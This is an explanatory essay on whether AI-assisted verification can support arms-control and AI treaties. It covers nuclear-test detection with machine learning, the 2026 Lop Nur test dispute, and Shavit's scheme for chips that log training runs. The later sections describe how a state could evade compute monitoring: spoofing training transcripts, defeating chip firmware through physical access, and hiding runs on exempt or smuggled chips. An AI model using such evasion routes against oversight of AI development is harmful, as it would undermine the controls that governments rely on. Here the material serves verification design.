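# Can AI-assisted verification overcome distrust in arms control and AI treaties?

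## What verification must do between states that distrust each other

Verification in arms control is any process the parties to an agreement use to judge whether the others are complying. Governments have relied on satellites, seismometers, spies and inspectors. They have also given up on agreements because no method satisfied both the inspecting state and the state being inspected. In AI-assisted verification, a newer idea, machine learning analyzes the evidence, or automated code examines secret data so that no human has to see it. Researchers have proposed it for older problems such as nuclear testing and for limits on AI itself.

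### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Each could detect explosions in the air or the sea from outside the other's borders. Underground tests were harder to detect reliably, because seismometers could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The Harvard Crimson reported that March that the United States maintained a state could conceal underground tests below five kilotons. It wanted on-site inspectors to deter such tests.

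The two sides had haggled for years over the number of inspections. Time's chronology of the talks records that in 1960 the Americans suggested 20 and the Soviets offered three. Moscow withdrew its offer in 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 Washington had come down to seven, and Moscow was again talking of two or three. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev held that more than three a year would be tantamount to spying. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had also talked informally, without an interpreter, to a Soviet deputy foreign minister, who apparently came away believing that Washington would accept two to four. Dean insisted that the figure had been eight to ten.

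When the last round opened in Moscow in July, Khrushchev refused any inspections. The negotiators turned to a narrower treaty, signed on 5 August, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. That month the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing higher-yield underground tests.

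Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the proposed numbers of inspections, three and seven, were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not technical findings. The history mostly supports this. Detection was improving enough that the American insistence on inspections seemed unwarranted to the Crimson, but the talks on a full ban still failed.

### When a deal can exist

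Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turn the Soviet complaint about spying into a general theory. Arming is expensive, and a deal to stop it could leave both sides better off. They argue that such deals are rare because of a transparency-security tradeoff, in which access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets an adversary could exploit. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons, for example, may also learn how to attack it. Without this tradeoff, fear of secret cheating would not explain why deals are rare, since a state could always let its rival inspect.

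They model two states. One might arm in secret. The other watches, and can respond with concessions or with something costly, such as counter-arming or war. The first state will not cheat covertly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A secret effort to arm costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. The cheater gets W if it succeeds and V if the deal collapses and punishment follows. The left side is what the cheater stands to lose. S is the surplus the two states gain from the deal, and therefore the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses S if the arming succeeds and becomes known, or if it fails and monitoring catches it, which happens with probability τ. δ discounts future payoffs.

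The inequality sets a minimum value for τ. That minimum is higher when arming is faster and when the weapons would shift the balance of power further. A limit of a hundred warheads therefore needs less scrutiny than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter much more when the other side has none.

Security concerns limit how much transparency a state will accept. As the watched state opens up, the watcher learns more that would help it in a war or an arms race. Past some point, the watcher would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal, and the watched state, foreseeing this, will refuse to open up that far. If the watcher's own intelligence can't reveal enough to deter cheating, a deal is possible only when monitoring can fill the gap without revealing enough to make an attack worthwhile.

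When a state's own intelligence is enough to verify compliance, its rival does not have to grant any access. This was true of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and of the naval limits that the great powers agreed between the world wars. Spies could count battleships under construction, but limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain resisted for fear of exposing its own weaknesses.

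Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing useful in a conflict, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat and whether or not the states trusted each other. This matters especially for AI-assisted verification, because a technique that proved compliance and disclosed nothing else would do more for arms control than any improvement in goodwill.

The result depends on some generous assumptions. The model assumes that monitoring can miss a violation but never raises a false alarm, whereas false alarms from earthquakes were a large part of the problem in 1963. It also assumes that enough cooperation can make detection certain, which is plausible for missile bases but much less obvious for computer code.

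The historical evidence is good but not conclusive. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War even though, as investigators later established, it had suspended its programs by 1996. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on earlier work, argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. The arms races they study, including those of the interwar years and the Cold War, account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. But they chose the cases, and the test-ban talks fit the theory only loosely. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections, then none, and a fixed limit on how much inspection he could accept does not explain the change. Domestic politics also matters, though Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a deal only because the tradeoff between transparency and security rules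 out monitoring strict enough to satisfy them. Vaynman's later book gives domestic politics a larger role. According to the summary that accompanies New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make agreements possible.

### Why AI is a hard case

On this theory, the tradeoff is worse when the thing to be limited is small, quick to make, spread over many sites or hard to tell from civilian equipment, and worse still when other secrets are kept nearby. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships with cyber weapons, and AI is closer to cyber weapons.

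An AI chip is a processor specialized for training and running large AI models in data centers. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and its size is measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days of continuous use at full speed. A treaty might require states to declare every training run above a figure like this.

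Data centers are easy to find, but it is harder to determine what they are being used for, because the same chips can train a forbidden model, train a permitted one, or answer customers' questions. Satellite images show the same roof and cooling plant in each case, and an inspector walking the aisles sees the same racks. Banning the chips would also deprive states of their civilian benefits. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces this dilemma across military technology generally.

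*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that a state acting alone can learn the broad shape of a rival's effort, such as its investment in chips and power, but cannot reliably learn what the chips compute. The report also plans for three developments that would make verification harder. Developers may learn to spread one training run over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. Better algorithms may get more capability out of the same number of FLOP, which would make any fixed FLOP threshold steadily less meaningful. Armies and intelligence agencies will want to use AI for their most secret work, so the machines that need checking will often hold those secrets.

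The Oxford report calls the party that tries to show its compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. In a treaty between the United States and China, each country would be both. The Prover's harder task is to show that something did not happen. It can prove that it carried out a declared training run by producing the finished model and the records, but proving that it carried out no other run requires accounting for all its chips, all the time. If it owned 100,000 of the chips described above and could account for 95 percent of them, the remaining 5,000 could complete the 30-day run in 60 days. The account would also omit any chips that the Verifier did not know existed.

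Part of the answer is a hash, a short string computed from data. Changing the data changes the string, and in practice nobody can recover the data from the string. A Prover that hands over a hash of its training records in January commits itself to those records but keeps them private. If the Verifier asks in June to have the records examined, a copy altered since January will not match the hash, but the Verifier can't tell from the hash whether the records were already false in January.

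### Two jobs for a machine

Analyzing evidence and examining secrets address different parts of the verification problem. A program that separates explosions from earthquakes extracts more information from recordings a state already has. It raises the chance of catching a cheater without further access, and a state can use it without its rival's permission. But Daley warns that better analysis may also extract more secrets from the same data.

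Software can examine a state's secrets in place of an inspector, but only if both sides cooperate. They agree on code that reads the Prover's private data and reports only whether the run was below the limit. The code need not involve machine learning, since comparing two hashes can be enough. This is meant to let a state accept closer checks without revealing more, but both sides have to trust the equipment. The Prover needs to know that it leaks nothing, and the Verifier needs to know that the Prover has not rigged it.

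In September 1962, Soviet and American scientists at the Pugwash conference endorsed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", as a means of verification. Khrushchev welcomed the idea. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, warned that the boxes would not replace inspections because so little was known about Soviet earthquakes, and Kennedy told Khrushchev that two or three stations were far too few. The stations could collect data without a visiting inspector, but nobody could yet interpret the recordings well enough to make inspections unnecessary.

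### What there is to verify in December 2026

There is very little. The United States and China have no binding limits on AI, and their public commitments are mostly promises to talk.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). The two governments did agree on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Shortly before the summit, officials held a first conversation on AI during their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

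It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place as a separate session. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Coverage of the Shenzhen meeting describes only what the leaders discussed on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both wanted "minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. In the Chinese readout, carried by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.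 relations*, Xi urges coordination on AI's security risks and on human control. The readout mentions no limits.

The day after the meeting, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This was the nearest thing to a rule that emerged, but it would be very hard to verify because a human approval leaves no trace that a satellite can see, and the proof lies inside military command systems. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious work. They are much more hopeful about rules on data-center computations, which they consider unverifiable today but verifiable after the same effort.

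The incident channel requires less of the two states, but it too lacks the details needed to judge compliance. Two days before Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Until the governments define a reportable incident, neither can show that the other failed to report one.

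On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems help to design their successors. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists among the signers Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, since a less cautious rival would gain, and that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed means of verifying that everyone has slowed. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said that they wanted only the option of a pause.

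## Machine learning and the detection of nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans the underground explosions that the 1963 treaty did not cover. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, or CTBTO (2026), which runs the monitoring network from Vienna, counts 178 ratifications, but the treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states on a special list have ratified it, and nine have not. The nine include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has declared a moratorium on testing, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force, so for now verification depends on interpreting signals from a distance.

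### From ground motion to a list of events

The International Monitoring System has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. Seismic stations record ground movement, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Only radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive material, can show that an explosion was nuclear, because a chemical explosion makes much the same waves that the other stations record.

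At each seismic station, software compares the average strength of the signal over a short window with the average over a longer one. When the ratio passes a set level, the software logs an "arrival", with its time, direction and amplitude. A second program in Vienna then searches for arrivals at different stations that could have come from a single source, and calculates the event's time and location. It produces automatic lists of events one, four and six hours after they happen. Analysts check the last list, correcting times, deleting false events and adding missed ones, and send a reviewed bulletin to the treaty's signatories.

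Grouping the arrivals is hard because the network logs many thousands a day, as many as 90 percent of them are noise, and nobody knows exactly how long a wave takes to cross a given stretch of the Earth's interior. In *NET-VISA*, Arora, Russell and Sudderth (2013) reported that the automated system missed nearly a third of the events in the relevant range of magnitudes, and that about half of the events it listed were not real.

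The CTBTO has not been consistent about how small an explosion its network can detect. On 30 October 2025, the day President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others, the CTBTO (2025) declared that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". The following February, the CTBTO (2026) put the threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. The second statement is more reliable, but the threshold can be lower at known test sites, where seismologists can compare a faint signal with recordings of earlier explosions. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 estimate by two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that the network could detect explosions of a few tons at these sites.

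### Reasoning from every station at once

NET-VISA, the software that Arora and colleagues began building in 2009, was an early attempt to improve the grouping step with machine learning. The older program builds events out of arrivals and ignores the stations that recorded nothing. NET-VISA looks for the set of events that best explains the data from the whole network, including the stations with no arrivals. If five nearby stations should have detected a supposed event and three of them recorded nothing, NET-VISA rates the event as less likely.

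The method applies Bayes' rule:

P(x | y) ∝ P(x) P(y | x)

Here x is a possible set of events and y is everything the stations logged. P(x) is the probability of those events before anyone looks at the data. Earthquakes recur in the same places, so the model puts 99.9 percent of the weight on the historical pattern. It spreads the remaining 0.1 percent evenly over the globe, since a secret test might take place where there is no history of earthquakes. P(y | x) is the probability of the logged arrivals if those events had happened, given each station's sensitivity, timing errors and rate of false arrivals. NET-VISA estimates most of these quantities from events that analysts have already reviewed. It then searches for the x that maximizes P(x)P(y | x) by proposing events, moving them, reassigning arrivals and discarding events with too little support.

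Arora and colleagues tested the model on seven days of data kept out of its training. It missed about 60 percent fewer of the events on the analysts' final list than the existing program did, without reporting more false ones. It also found some events that the analysts had overlooked but other seismic networks confirmed. A model trained on earthquakes might dismiss an explosion in a quiet region. In a later trial on data from 2013, which included a North Korean test, the evidence from the seismic arrivals far outweighed the penalty for an unusual location.

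The CTBTO uses NET-VISA to supplement an older program. Since January 2018, analysts have worked through the older program's list of events first and then looked at what NET-VISA adds. Between July 2018 and July 2019, NET-VISA's list contained 86 percent of the events in the reviewed bulletin, against 70 percent for the older program, so it missed a little under half as many. This comparison probably overstates NET-VISA's advantage, because the analysts could see its suggestions when they compiled the bulletin. Roughly half the events on each program's list never reached the bulletin. In 2024 the two programs were running side by side. In *Machine learning, deep learning and high-performance computing*, a talk at the CTBTO's conference, Burnaev (2025) presented deep learning as something the network might use in the future.

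NET-VISA uses only the logged arrivals, so it ignores most of what the seismometer recorded. The system described in *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) models the waveforms themselves. Explosions at one site produce very similar waveforms, as five North Korean tests did at a single station, so a program that models their shape can detect a repeat too faint for ordinary detection to log as an arrival.

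### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

After detecting a seismic event, analysts still have to determine whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. Most earthquakes happen when rock slips along a fault, whereas an explosion pushes rock outward on all sides. Seismologists describe the deformation at the source with a moment tensor, a set of six numbers calculated from the recorded waves. If they scale the tensors to remove differences in event size, each one is a point on a sphere in six-dimensional space. Explosions and earthquakes cluster in different regions of that sphere.

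Earlier methods treated these clusters as round. In *Seismic moment tensor classification using elliptical distribution functions on the hypersphere*, Hoggard, Scealy and Delbridge (2024) showed that they are stretched and fitted elongated distributions to them. Their model assigns each new event a probability of being an explosion based on where it falls. It is a statistical model and does not use a neural network. Hoggard, of the Australian National University, told LabOnline that the change raised the success rate from 82 to 99 percent on 140 known American explosions (*Underground nuclear tests now 99% detectable, scientists say*, 2024). The model also identified all six North Korean tests.

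The LabOnline headline overstates this result. The 99 percent figure is a share of known explosions, and most American tests were in the Nevada desert, where seismic records are thorough. The false alarm rate matters just as much for a working monitoring system. Analysts in Vienna logged about 43,000 events in 2013, nearly all of them natural. A method that mislabeled even 1 percent of those as explosions would produce more than 400 suspected nuclear tests a year. The model also needs a moment tensor as input, and a very weak signal at one or two stations may not yield a reliable one.

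### Measuring the smallest tests

Some tests are too small for distant seismometers to register. The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion" but does not define the term. The United States proposed interpreting it as a zero-yield standard, which prohibits any explosive experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Other nuclear-armed states have largely followed this interpretation. States may still compress plutonium with explosives, as long as the reaction dies away.

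The number of neutrons N in the plutonium changes over time as

dN/dt = α(t)N

Compression raises α. The test is subcritical and permitted if α stays below zero, but supercritical and banned if α rises above zero even for an instant. The energy released grows exponentially with α, but the standard sets no limit on energy.

de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, asked what inspectors could learn afterwards from the debris. Such tests usually take place inside a steel vessel underground. Fission leaves radioactive products that emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, some of which pass through the steel, and a larger yield leaves more of them. Inspectors could compare the strength of each product's gamma line with that of a line from the leftover plutonium, which largely cancels out the effect of how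 the debris has spread. The ratio rises with the yield. Unfortunately it also depends on the mass of plutonium, the thickness of the steel, the time since the test and the arrangement of the plutonium beforehand, any of which the inspectors may not know.

So the researchers simulated tests across the plausible range of all these factors, and trained models to estimate the yield without those factors as inputs. They combined 1,000 yields with 11 delays of 30 to 365 days, six vessel thicknesses, ten plutonium masses and two starting arrangements, for a total of 1.32 million tests. For each test, they simulated five measuring times with ten draws of random noise each, producing 66 million spectra. They took 82 gamma-line ratios from each usable spectrum. XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of those before it, performed best of the six methods. It narrowly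 beat another tree-based method and did better than a small neural network.

The model performed well for measurements taken up to a year after a test. It determined whether a test had exceeded 1 kg of TNT with more than 95 percent accuracy, even when the yield was only 100 g above or below that limit. With a 10 kg limit, it wrongly flagged 13 percent of permitted 9 kg tests and missed 2 percent of forbidden 13 kg tests. Its yield estimates were off by 12.4 percent on average.

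These results also come from simulated data. The same simulator produced the model's training data and the test spectra, so the model's accuracy shows that the ratios carry enough information, but not how well the simulator matches a real vessel. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues do not expect states to hand over real measurements for training. They also found that a model trained on a narrow range of conditions did badly outside that range, and they recommend training on a broad one.

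An experiment at Idaho National Laboratory suggests that models can perform much worse on sensors they were not trained on. *Using machine learning to automate seismoacoustic process monitoring* (2026) describes an attempt to recognize the operation of a machine that chops nuclear fuel, using three nearby sensors. When the researchers trained and tested a model on the same sensor, the best one, again XGBoost, reached 94 percent on F1, a score that combines missed detections and false alarms. On sensors that the models had not trained on, the best scores were between 56 and 69 percent, even though the sensors were on the same kind of equipment. These results may not carry over to nuclear tests, and the drop may be smaller for gamma rays, whose energies are the same everywhere.

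Access is a bigger obstacle. The simulated detector sits 20 cm from the vessel, inside one of the most secret places a nuclear-armed state has. Even with access, inspectors would learn the yield from the spectrum, while the rule concerns α. A typical subcritical test yields the equivalent of about 0.1 mg of TNT, and none can release more than a few tens of grams, so a higher yield must come from a supercritical test. Between those two values, a spectrum alone cannot show whether the chain reaction sustained itself. The method could therefore expose a violation of the zero-yield standard, but a low reading would not prove compliance.

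de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues suggest changing the rule to fit what inspectors can measure. During the treaty negotiations the United States proposed a limit of 1.8 kg and Britain one of 45 kg, before both gave way to zero yield. The researchers are fairly confident that a limit of about 1 g would make such tests useless to a newcomer designing a warhead. They are much less sure that it would restrain states that already have advanced arsenals.

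A yield limit would also ease the conflict between transparency and security, because inspectors would only need to learn whether a test was above or below the limit, and the host may regard the exact yield as secret. Their detector would still record the whole spectrum, though, and anyone who had the spectrum could use it to estimate the yield itself. A cautious host would want equipment that both sides trust to hide the spectrum and display only "above" or "below".

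### The accusation of February 2026

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had tried to muffle the seismic signal. He also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. On 11 February Ambassador Li Song cited the CTBTO's reply as proof that the charge was "completely groundless", according to *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Li accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

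Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw gave the details on 17 February. Yeaw said the event occurred at 9:18 GMT near the Lop Nur test site, and that the Makanchi station in Kazakhstan recorded it at magnitude 2.75 (Hudson Institute transcript, *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New*, 2026). Yeaw saw very little chance that it was anything but a single explosion, because mines fire their charges in sequence and an earthquake would look different.

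Once it had a time to check, the CTBTO reported that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds and about 60 km apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO said it could not assess their cause with confidence from this data alone. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, also found a signal at 9:18. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the ratio of wave types fitted an explosion, but that the signal was weak and came from a single station, so a natural event remained possible. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found nothing conclusive in the images for or against the allegation.

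Both governments claimed more than the evidence supports. The CTBTO says its network can identify tests with yields of about 500 tonnes or more. The network can detect smaller events, but neither its failure to identify one as a test nor a single faint recording is enough to establish whether China conducted a test.

A more sensitive search of the seismic data can find more events, but it also leaves more small events to explain. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched the network's data for 21 to 23 June with waveform templates from past events, a matching technique rather than machine learning. The official bulletin lists one event in the region for those dates, which Kitov considers too strong to be the suspected test. The templates found 30. Twenty of them fell between 6:00 and 15:00 and only one between midnight and 6:00, a pattern that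 suggests mines and other industry. Analysts would still have to review all 30. Kitov did not have Yeaw's exact time and did not try to match any of the events to it.

Identifying the cause is harder because the recordings are limited. A classifier cannot recover data from stations that did not register the event, and it has few examples of known explosions this small to learn from. The United States is trying to supply more examples, and on 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). This may help identify future events, although the Idaho result shows that what a model learns in one place may not hold in another.

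Even if a better model had classified the 2020 event as an explosion, the seismic record would not show whether it was nuclear or whether any chain reaction had sustained itself. The gamma-ray method might have helped answer both questions, but only if China had admitted inspectors to the vessel. The study's simulations also extend only to one year after a test, whereas the accusation came more than five and a half years after the event.

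It also matters who does the analysis. Yeaw referred to additional data without publishing it, and later acknowledged that some countries may not fully trust American assessments, as VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research center on disarmament, reported. An inspection under the treaty would carry more weight, but none can take place until the holdouts ratify, including both the accuser and the accused. When the US Senate declined to ratify the treaty in 1999, one reason given was that the monitoring was inadequate.

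## Verification built into AI chips

Monitors of nuclear tests have to work with whatever signals reach them. Governments could ask more of AI chips, because a manufacturer can design a chip to record evidence of its own use. Verification features in the chip or its firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware, are on-chip mechanisms. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a detailed plan for one. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind announced in 2022.)

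Shavit assumes a Prover that will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. The Verifier wants to know whether the Prover has used a large number of chips for a forbidden training run. The rule might limit the FLOP used in training, or it might concern the training data or how well the finished model does on a test of dangerous skills.

### From chip memory to training record

A large model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not fit in one chip's memory. Developers split them into shards and put one on each chip, so during training every chip holds an up-to-date piece of the model.

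In Shavit's scheme, the firmware interrupts each chip at random moments, so that the Prover can't prepare for them. It copies the chip's shard to storage that the Prover controls and computes a hash of the copy. It then saves the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts. The hash commits the Prover to the shard without revealing it.

A shard alone does not show whether the run was legal, so the Prover must also keep a training transcript. This contains the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. Retraining from the same transcript would produce almost exactly the same weights. A shard contains millions of numbers or more, so an unrelated run would practically never produce the same one. If the Prover must supply a transcript matching each shard,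 it should therefore have to disclose the run that actually produced the shard.

Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original, so the Verifier repeats only a few segments. It takes a checkpoint Wᵢ, trains for k steps on the data in the transcript, and compares the result, W′ᵢ₊ₖ, with the checkpoint that the Prover saved at that point:

‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The test allows a small difference ε because hardware noise makes even two honest runs drift apart.

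The Prover would not want a rival to see any of this material, so it first hands over only hashes of the transcript. It then loads the transcript itself into a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips with no outside connection that both parties trust. Code on the cluster confirms that the hashes match, repeats the chosen segments and checks the run against the rules, and the Verifier learns only the results.

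The weakest part of the scheme is the transcript. Shavit adapted the idea from "proof of learning", a method for showing who trained a model. Researchers have spoofed this method, meaning they produced false proofs that passed the original checks. A state is better equipped to spoof than the impostors proof of learning was meant to stop, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computation on a fake than the original run used. Under Shavit's definition of a secure protocol, verification must take at most a time J, and any method of faking a transcript in less than a time F must have at most a tiny chance of success. Shavit did not have a protocol that provably met this standard. Two years later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, still listed tests for spoofed code and data among the open research problems.

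As a partial defense, the Prover could commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't know what the snapshots will contain. The Verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with some of its methods, so that a Prover risks failing a test it did not expect. Committing in advance works poorly for some reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data as it goes. This limitation matters more than it did in 2023 because leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

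The firmware is also vulnerable. Chipmakers would sign only versions that log snapshots, and the chip would refuse to run any others. But security engineers generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat such protections, and the Prover keeps the chips in its own buildings. Shavit argues that inspectors must therefore examine the hardware as well, because most such attacks damage a chip in ways that are very hard to hide. Physical inspection can give the Verifier confidence in the stored hashes, but it does not help with a faked transcript.

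### How many chips to inspect

An inspector would check the chip's serial number to confirm that the Prover still has the chip, then read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. A Prover that did not want foreigners in its data center could remove the storage drives and ship the servers to a neutral site.

The Verifier needs to find only one chip with a snapshot from the forbidden run. Shavit calculates the number of random inspections as

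s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC)(1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × Tₘ / T

Here s is the number of chips to inspect every Tₘ days, and p is the chance of detection that the Verifier wants. H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the FLOP that one chip performs in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the Prover owns. Each chip takes an average of f snapshots a day. The run needs H / (aT) chips, so H / (aTC) is the share of the Prover's chips that took part. The chance that a participating chip took at least one snapshot in Tₘ days is 1 − e^(−fTₘ).

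One of Shavit's examples is a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the projected requirement for a 280-billion-parameter model trained on Chinchilla's principles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the run would occupy about 3,830 H100s for 30 days, or 3.8 percent of the chips if the Prover owns 100,000. At 0.1 snapshots a day, 95 percent of the participating chips will have taken a snapshot within 30 days, so about 3.6 percent of all the Prover's chips will hold evidence of the run. Each inspection then has a 96.4 percent chance of finding nothing, and the chance that 62 in a row find nothing is about 10 percent. So 62 inspections every 30 days, or about 755 a year, give a 90 percent chance of detection. Shavit's table gives 771 a year, apparently from a linear approximation to the logarithm. A 99 percent chance would take twice as many inspections.

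Smaller training runs are much harder to catch. With the same 100,000 chips, catching a run the size of GPT-3's (3.1 × 10²³ FLOP) would take about 24,300 inspections a year, compared with about 60 for a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The guarantee applies only to runs that go well over the limit. A snapshot from the first H FLOP is not evidence of a violation, because the Prover could have stopped there, so the formula gives the chance of catching a run that reaches 2H. To cover runs that reach the legal limit, a Verifier can set H at half that limit, but it then needs about twice as many inspections.

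Several companies might also contribute a few chips each to one secret run, perhaps on their government's orders. To address this, Shavit suggests treating all the chips in the world as a single stock. For ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching the 280-billion-parameter run would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

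This estimate already allowed for years of growth, since ten million such chips have the capacity of 30 million H100s. The number of inspections rises in proportion to the world's total capacity and falls in proportion to the size of the run. Today's stock probably amounts to tens of millions of H100s. If it is 60 million, catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 460 inspectors. The largest runs now exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and fewer than 50 inspectors could catch one of those. If better algorithms made it necessary to lower the treaty's limit to 10²⁴ FLOP, about 4,600 inspectors would be needed. Even that seems affordable for a treaty that major powers cared about, so the number of inspectors is not the main obstacle.

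### Chips that escape the count

The formula assumes the Verifier can choose from every chip the Prover owns. Shavit acknowledges that this would not be true at first. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and there was no reliable way to tell those programs from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging. In the example above, if 4 percent of the Prover's chips were exempt, those chips could complete the whole forbidden run in 30 days. The guarantee covers only the monitored chips, and Shavit hopes Verifiers could press for a larger share over time.

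Chips already sold are another gap. By 2023 companies had bought hundreds of thousands, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to retrofit or even find them. Shavit expected these chips to matter less as faster ones replaced them. Replacing them closes the gap only if the new chips have the logging features, and Baker and colleagues found that many verification technologies had yet to be built or seriously tested.

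Shavit proposes tracking new chips from the factory onward. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips of the necessary quality. Monitors could film the key machines, follow the silicon through cutting and packaging, and enter each finished chip in a directory of owners. If a shipment disappeared, its last holder would be responsible. Monitoring the factories is probably easier than tracking chips after they leave. The United States already restricts which chips can go to China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, told senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were still getting computers with Nvidia chips into the country.

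Shavit leaves two problems outside the scheme. It can't detect small training runs, some of which could produce harmful models, and policing them would mean watching people's personal computers. It also can't contain a model that already exists, because anyone who obtains the weights can copy them undetected and run the model on consumer hardware.

### From reporting violations to preventing them

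Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, build on the idea that a chip that can log a training run could also block it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explores the approach for the British research agency ARIA. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and could produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. Baker and colleagues class the design as off-chip because the monitoring happens outside the AI chip.

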